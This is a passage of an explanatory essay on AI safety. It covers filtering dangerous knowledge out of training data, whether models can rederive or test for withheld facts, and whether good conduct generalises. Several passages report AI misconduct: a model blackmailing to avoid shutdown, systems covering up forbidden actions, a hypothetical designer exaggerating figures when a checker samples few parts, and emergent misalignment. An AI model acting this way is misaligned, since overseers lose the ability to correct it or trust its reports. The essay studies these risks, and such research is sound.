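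Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on web pages. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Across all the evaluations, dropping questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the models. Much of the remaining gap may come from errors computers made when transcribing the old texts from scans. A model evidently doesn't need facts about the last century to acquire basic skills.

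It may need them for harder ones. Levine and colleagues showed historical models a few programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than modern ones, though their results improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the problem was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, but one changed character in up to 100 attempts is weak evidence.

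### Could a model rediscover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which researchers would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on such attempts, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. Hla gave it the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, along with observations that had puzzled physicists, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but it mostly failed and produced phrases that sounded like old physics without explaining anything.

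Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that this kind of failure is built into language models. He accepts that a model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But he says Einstein reached those assumptions through a leap that the little data available couldn't justify on its own, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of such leaps. If he is right, developers could keep a model from recovering a theory by withholding the theory's assumptions.

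The historical models are too weak to answer this question. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones, and 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions. They also trained talkie to hold a conversation, not to work through hard problems. A fair test would give a historical model as much reinforcement learning on problems from its own period as developers give modern models on mathematics.

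A recent result in mathematics is evidence against such a strong claim. Zhang reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some new abstractions. He added that it had also combined ideas already in the literature, so it had much more to build on than a model from 1911 would.

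Mullainathan is less impressed by how models learn laws from data. He and his colleagues gave a model simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something useful about orbits, but it arrived at a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. It was a specialised predictor, not a strong general reasoner, so the result shows only that learning to predict a pattern doesn't guarantee finding the principle behind it.

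Levine and colleagues suggest testing historical models on later inventions, and their examples need very different amounts of outside information. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers rests on definitions and logic, so a strong enough reasoner could in principle derive its results without experiments. Xerography, which Chester Carlson patented in 1942, needs a material that holds an electric charge in the dark and loses it in the light. Finding one good enough for an office copier took years of experiments. If reasoning mainly recovers derivable knowledge, then as historical models improve, they should reinvent Turing's machine long before they can specify a working photocopier.

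### Reading the answer

A model can recover a missing fact most easily when it is given that fact. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazard-related biology out of their models' training data, and also tested those models with the information supplied. They had another model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't read the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

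A model that had never trained on a subject could use information about it as soon as someone supplied it. This helps Drexler's plan, because his specialists are supposed to work that way, but it is also a problem for the plan, because anyone who can supply the information can use the same skill. The test was very easy, though, because the abstract contained the answer. It shows that the models could find a fact in an unfamiliar text, but not that they could reason about the subject as well as a model trained extensively on it.

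*KoAGE* required slightly more of the models: they had to infer the definitions of unfamiliar new words from context. Seeing one example of a word in use, without its definition, raised the share of exact definitions to only 25.8%.

O'Brien and colleagues could prevent their models from using supplied facts by adding "circuit breaking", which trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles its internal processing. But circuit breaking and every other defence they tried failed when they combined further training with supplied passages.

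O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own computers could use the weakness to its advantage. It could store sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. A trusted vaccine researcher would then get full answers from the same filtered model that gives untrusted users partial ones.

### Ten choices with eight options

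A model that can neither infer a fact nor look it up may still find it by experiment. Suppose a potter wants to recreate a lost glaze. The recipe involves ten choices, such as which metal to add and how fast to cool the kiln, each with eight options. The potter has no reason to prefer one option over another.

If a firing reveals only whether the whole recipe is right, the potter has to search through 8^10 recipes, or about 1.07 billion. At one firing a day, that would take about 1.5 million years on average. If the potter can test each choice separately, because the metal alone determines the colour and the cooling speed alone determines the pattern of cracks, the search is much shorter. Seven failures on one choice leave only the eighth option, so the potter needs at most 7 × 10 = 70 firings, or ten weeks.

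Reasoning also helps. If knowledge of chemistry rules out six of the eight options for every choice, only 2^10 = 1,024 recipes remain, which makes the search about a million times smaller for a potter who can test only whole recipes. Testing them all would take under three years, while testing the choices separately would take at most ten days. Even if the potter couldn't rule out any options, testing the choices separately would still be far faster than testing the 1,024 whole recipes.

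In terms of information, each choice among eight options is worth log₂(8) = 3 bits, so the recipe holds 30. A yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit. After k such results, the potter's final answer can depend on them in at most 2^k ways, so the chance of getting the whole recipe right is at most

2^k / 2^30.

With 20 results, the chance is 1 in 1,024, however brilliant the potter is. So besides controlling training data, developers can limit what a system discovers by strictly limiting its experiments, provided it has no other source of information. But it is hard to know how many bits the system lacks. A potter who has already narrowed each choice to two options lacks only 10 bits, so 20 results would be more than enough. Drexler's warning that the extent of a system's inferences may be very hard to judge applies here too.

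Real experiments are usually harder than the glaze example. If the choices interact in pairs, so that the right metal depends on the cooling speed, the potter has five pairs with 64 combinations each and may need 5 × 63 = 315 firings. Chance can add even more. If the right option succeeds 80% of the time and a wrong one 70%, telling them apart takes about 122 firings, as with Treutlein and colleagues' coins. Seventy such tests would take 8,540 firings, or about 23 years at one firing a day.

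Human beings invented existing technologies without being told how, but they relied on experiment as well as reasoning. They had workshops and laboratories, and often spent decades on failed attempts. Their success therefore doesn't show that a sufficiently intelligent model could rederive any existing technology by reasoning alone, though some people cite it as evidence that one could.

Current models are good at learning from feedback. GPT-5.4 did far better in Brainfuck once it could run unlimited tests, and GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 came from acting in unfamiliar environments and observing what happened.

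### Where feedback is fast

How well a filter works therefore depends on how much of a subject a system can derive and how quickly it can test the rest. This is a rough comparison of four fields.

| Field | What a strong reasoner can derive | What has to come from outside | Time for one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Theorems and proofs | Names and notation | Often seconds |
| Computer security | Flaws in a program it can read and run | Passwords, and which programs an organisation uses | Often seconds |
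| Engineering | Forces and heat flow, from known laws | Measured properties of materials | Minutes in simulation, weeks in a workshop |
| Laboratory biology | Some behaviour, from related organisms | How a particular organism responds to particular conditions | Days to months |

Withholding mathematics from a model that reasons well about mathematics would achieve little. If developers removed every proof of a theorem from the training data, the model might find a new one, and a computer could check it. The model wouldn't know the theorem's name, but the name is of little importance.

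Much of computer security is similar, because a program's code determines what the program does. Many old programs stored years as two digits. A programmer who had never heard of the "millennium bug" could read such a program and see that it would confuse 2000 with 1900, then confirm this by changing the computer's clock. A model that is good at programming and can run code can find many flaws in the same way, so removing texts about security might slow it down without stopping it. Passwords are different because they are arbitrary. A well-designed login page also shows only whether the whole password is correct, so an attacker, like the potter who can test only whole recipes, can't work it out one part at a time. This protects a long random password from even a perfect reasoner.

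Laboratory biology depends much more on facts that someone has to measure. For example, no general principle reveals the temperature at which a newly found strain of yeast makes the best bread. Related strains offer clues, as related viruses did when the genome model Evo 2 predicted viruses its developers had excluded. But a baker still has to test the yeast, each loaf takes hours, and results vary from batch to batch. Filtering should therefore stay effective for longer in laboratory biology, provided the missing facts can't be found with a quick search.

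That advantage could shrink as experiments become automated. Zhang reports that some research teams are building systems in which AI chooses and plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the results are used to form new hypotheses. Withholding information from such a system would do little good if it could run thousands of experiments unsupervised, so developers would also need to control its access to the laboratory.

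### Do search tools make filtering pointless?

Most facts in a filter's target subject are already published, so a model with a search engine may be able to look them up instead of deriving or testing them. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, gives this as one reason the company decided not to rely on filtering to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities. Removing enough to make a real difference would probably have meant discarding much ordinary biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Wei expects filtering to become even less effective as models do more of their own research. Anthropic prefers classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges.

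Critics of filtering have a more general argument, which would apply even to a perfect filter.

1. A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject can still search for it and understand what it finds.
2. Developers therefore have to train the model not to do this, or monitor it and step in.
3. If those safeguards work, they would also stop a model that had the knowledge in its weights, so the filter adds nothing.

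The last step holds only if the safeguards are almost perfect. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous request in 20, and the filtered model fails at half of those that get through because it can't find what it needs. Filtering then halves the successes, from 5% of dangerous requests to 2.5%. A developer can also inspect a model's search queries and block certain pages, but can't easily see when the model uses a fact stored in its weights.

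The argument also depends on the developer still controlling the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a monitor and train away its refusals, so the gaps in its knowledge may be the most durable protection left. Such a user can still connect the model to a search engine, but O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could then search directly and the model would add little.

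That is more convincing for experts than for beginners. An expert knows what to search for and can tell a reliable paper from a poor one. A beginner may not, but a model that already knew the subject could make up for this. Filtering takes away some of that help, especially when the facts are scattered through specialist papers. But a capable agent can choose the search terms, compare the sources and explain the result, so a beginner loses less from filtering as the agent gets better at research.

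O'Brien and colleagues' experiment can't show how large this loss is, because the models received the right abstract with each question and never had to find it. Researchers could measure it with a harmless laboratory task, such as cultivating a hard-to-grow species of moss. They would give beginners either a filtered or an unfiltered model, with or without a search tool, and count how many succeeded. If the filter made a difference only without the search tool, Wei's concern would be justified for that kind of task.

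Anthropic's evidence is also hard to assess from outside. A member of O'Brien's team pointed out that Wei didn't describe the filters or the tests, and gave no figures for how much the filters reduced dangerous abilities or related harmless ones. Wei acknowledges that more research could have improved the results, and doesn't rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses. To reduce the harm to science, the same member of O'Brien's team suggested that a company could train a public model on filtered data, then train a copy on the missing material and offer it only to registered biologists.

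## Do good conduct and safeguards carry over when knowledge is added?

Plans to keep a system ignorant usually do so only temporarily, and a strong reasoner may work out withheld facts without permission. But developers can only test how a system behaves with the knowledge it has at the time, so they have to assume that its good conduct will persist when it learns more. This is also a transfer problem, in which the system's aims have to carry over as well as its skills.

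### Two goals that earn the same score

The best-known example of aims failing to carry over comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

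More tests of the same kind couldn't have revealed the problem. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" require the same moves in every training level. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely will still think so after a thousand perfect runs. The observer can tell them apart only in a level where they conflict. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in about 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer, so the problem can be easy to fix once someone knows what to vary.

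Keeping a system ignorant can hide such conflicts. Suppose a system that designs aircraft has to report the strength of every part, and a checking program compares its figures with a simulation. The system may have learned to report the true figure, or to report whatever the checker will accept. As long as it believes that the checker tests every part, it will report honestly either way. Then it learns that the checker tests only one part in ten. If it aims for acceptance rather than truth, it may start exaggerating, even though its aim and skill haven't changed, because it now has a 90% chance of getting away with any single exaggeration.

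New knowledge can also change a system's picture of the world so that its old goals are no longer well defined, which *Value generalisation theory of change* calls "model splintering." For example, a system that knows only about shapes and temperatures might learn to keep warm moving objects away from a furnace. Once it learns that some of these objects are forklift trucks and others are engineers in protective suits, the old goal doesn't settle which of them to let through.

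### Do skills or values generalise further?

Alignment is the match between a system's aims and what its developers intend. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He compared good reasoning to a well that systems slide into, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and to money. But a good reasoner can pursue almost any goal, and no similar force pulls its goal towards what its developers want.

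Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than starting to value descendants above everything else. Soares expects AI to reach a similar "sharp left turn", when its skills start to work far outside its training but its alignment does not extend as far. For example, a system might learn in games to let its operators remove it, but later realise that it can't achieve much once it is switched off.

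*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire, gives a reason why flaws in values might last longer than flaws in skill. Suppose a model has learned to guess that answers to logarithm problems begin with 2. If it uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge, the simulation will go wrong and the model can trace the mistake. But if training meant to make the model kind also made it want people to depend on it, acting on that desire wouldn't make any calculation fail, and the model would judge the desire by the values it already has.

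Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, just as it is easier to check a proof than to find one. When developers train a model on human ratings, the part that predicts the ratings is often a small addition to a large network, yet it works well. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also have plenty of material on human values to learn from, because people discuss their values constantly. A model that judges outcomes can also treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad.

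Millidge is mainly concerned with recognising good outcomes, while Soares is mainly concerned with aiming for them. Soares expects systems to answer moral questions well before the sharp left turn, and doesn't find this reassuring. Millidge's argument addresses Soares's concern only if developers use the system's good judgement to train its actions. Millidge acknowledges that a system trained this way may exploit its judge's mistakes if it is much more powerful than the judge. The comparison with proofs is also imperfect, because a proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas the effects of a plan may take years to appear.

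Soares says he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance what those thresholds are. He admits that sceptics may not see convincing evidence until it is too late. AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems and mastered unfamiliar environments without an obvious collapse in their conduct. This seems like modest evidence against his view. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

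Millidge's view would be hard to defend if models often recognised that something was wrong and did it anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fictional test in which a company plans to shut down an AI system. The model noted that using an employee's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then decided that its goal was more important. But it also called the matter an ethical grey area, so its judgement wasn't sound either.

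### When narrow training has broad effects

Narrow training can change a model's conduct broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when they changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the examples no longer suggested that the assistant wanted to harm anyone.

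This matters for the plan to add knowledge later, because training on a new subject can also teach a model how to behave. *Selective Generalization* warns that training a model on documents about cheating its reward system may lead it to cheat, and notes Anthropic's finding that training Claude 4 on AI safety data made its alignment worse. Just adding examples of good conduct to the training data wasn't enough to prevent such effects. Supplying facts in a prompt avoids this risk because it doesn't change the weights. But a fact supplied this way could still change the model's conduct, as a single fact about the checker could for the aircraft designer.

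### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues tried to improve Claude's conduct in tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar temptations and resisted them. They then rewrote the answers in those examples so that the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons. In a third approach, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training.

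| Training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons and more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Giving advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on cases like the tests didn't improve results in separate audits for many other kinds of misconduct, but training on advice did, with far less text. This is encouraging for Millidge, because practice at judging other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted when it faced its own.

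The quality of the advice mattered much more than its subject. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so this result doesn't prove that the reasons caused the improvement. The comparison in the table is better evidence, because the assistant resisted temptation in both versions of the examples.

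Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Together these lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from the documents survived later RL, but the RL tasks in this experiment were designed to discourage harmful behaviour. A test of whether good conduct survives training that rewards something else would be more useful for Drexler's plan.

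OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a more direct test, using three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly, and the third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, programming and other reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good examples scored best and the copy trained on bad examples scored worst. On conversations less similar to the documents, those two copies usually scored about the same. In tests where the models carried out tasks, all three scored about the same on average.

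This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, but the two results agree about blackmail. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the copy trained on good examples did better than either of the others. Kutasov's documents might also have helped more in general because many described Claude itself. The amount of text may matter too. OpenAI acknowledges that its roughly 340 million tokens of documents may not have been enough, and Kutasov and colleagues found that larger sets of documents worked better. The reasoning training improved conduct on all the conversation tests except blackmail. This counts against the idea that conduct must get worse as skill grows, although the gain in skill was fairly small compared with what Soares has in mind.

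In December 2026 Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not the result of a single experiment, but his team investigates misconduct by current models, and he wrote seven months after the same company's more hopeful results. Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct seems to help that conduct carry over, but not reliably enough to skip testing after adding knowledge.

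Bad conduct learned from a few thousand coding examples can spread to other situations, while good conduct often appears only in situations like those in training. One possible explanation is that the bad examples reveal more about character. An assistant that refuses to commit blackmail may be decent, or may only have learned to avoid that situation, whereas one that secretly gives people unsafe code is harder to mistake for a decent assistant. If this is right, giving a good reason for good behaviour helps because it rules out some of the other explanations for that behaviour.

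### How far the likeness to people goes

People also transfer what they learn more widely when they understand the principle behind it, as Judd's boys did with refraction. Fong and colleagues' statistics lessons worked best when they combined a rule with examples, and Kutasov and colleagues similarly concluded that combining principles with demonstrations works best.

A reason helps in both cases because it shows which features of an example matter. Suppose two new employees learn to turn down gifts from suppliers. One has read that the company wants to prevent bribery, and the other that it wants to keep the office tidy. If a supplier offers a free holiday, the first will probably refuse, but the second may accept because a holiday doesn't clutter the office. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two language models with identical alignment training could adopt different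 values, depending on which statement of principles they had been trained on beforehand.

If what a model already knows affects what it learns from an example, a system taught good conduct before facts about the world may learn a different lesson from the one its developers intend. The developers might do better to teach conduct again after every large addition to the system's knowledge than to assume it learned the intended lesson the first time.

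The comparison with people has an important limit, because Judd's boys already wanted to hit the target and the theory only told them how. Training in good conduct must also give a system the right goals, since someone who understands why fraud is wrong can still commit it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, so they weren't merely reciting it. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, which leaves some doubt about whether they had adopted the beliefs they described.

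### Refusing unfamiliar questions

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can be easier to train to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of training data, then trained their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary requests. The model whose training data had blanks in place of medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

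Other kinds of filtering didn't have this benefit. A model that could read medical words but had never been trained to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. A model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions, so it hadn't learned to tell the two apart.

Earlier studies of abusive language found that models trained on less of it could be worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond well. Rathi and Radford think their medical results differed because medical questions contain words that their filtered model had hardly ever seen, so it could learn to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. But an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. To see what is wrong with "You're so brave to wear that", a model has to understand how people use such remarks, which it learns partly from examples of people being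 unkind.

Their other tests support this explanation. A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical words from other words almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it struggled to tell neurology words from infectious disease words. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble teaching it to answer questions about headaches while refusing questions about spreading a disease.

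A refusal that depends on unfamiliarity may also disappear when the subject becomes familiar. If developers later teach the model medicine, medical words will no longer stand out, and the model may start answering questions it used to refuse. Researchers could check this by teaching medicine to the filtered model after its refusal training, without adding new examples of refusal. If refusals became much rarer, developers would have to teach the safeguard again each time they added a subject.

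### Recognising harm to people

Kumar and Garrabrant want some systems to know nothing about people's values, partly so that the systems can't aim to impress their judges. But a system that knows nothing about people also can't recognise harm to them. If asked for a cheap spray that kills beetles and stays on leaves when it rains, it might choose a chemical that damages children's lungs, without meaning to hurt anyone, because nothing it knows implies that children's lungs matter.

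Developers could give the system a list of harms to avoid, but they would have to think of all of them. Suppose a design could cause harm in 20 ways, and developers have an independent 95% chance of remembering each one. The chance that their list is complete is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A system that knew more about people might notice a harm missing from the list, such as the risk to children at a nearby playground.

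Millidge's suggestion of treating uncertain outcomes as bad doesn't help much here. A system that knows people exist but nothing else about them should be uncertain how any design will affect them, so under this rule it would reject every design. If it doesn't know that people exist, it won't consider effects on them at all, and the rule won't make it cautious about them.

Developers could instead have the designs judged by people, or by a separate system that knows about people, as Drexler proposed in 2019. This should work well when a checker can see the harm by examining the finished design. But the checker needs the knowledge that developers withheld from the designer, so safety depends on how the checker behaves. A checker that understands people might learn to deceive them.

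Withholding only narrow technical details avoids most of this difficulty. A system can understand that poisoning people is wrong without knowing how to make a poison, so filtering out the recipe needn't weaken its judgement about harm. Withholding everything about human beings is much riskier, because the system would lack the knowledge it needs to recognise most of the harm it could do.
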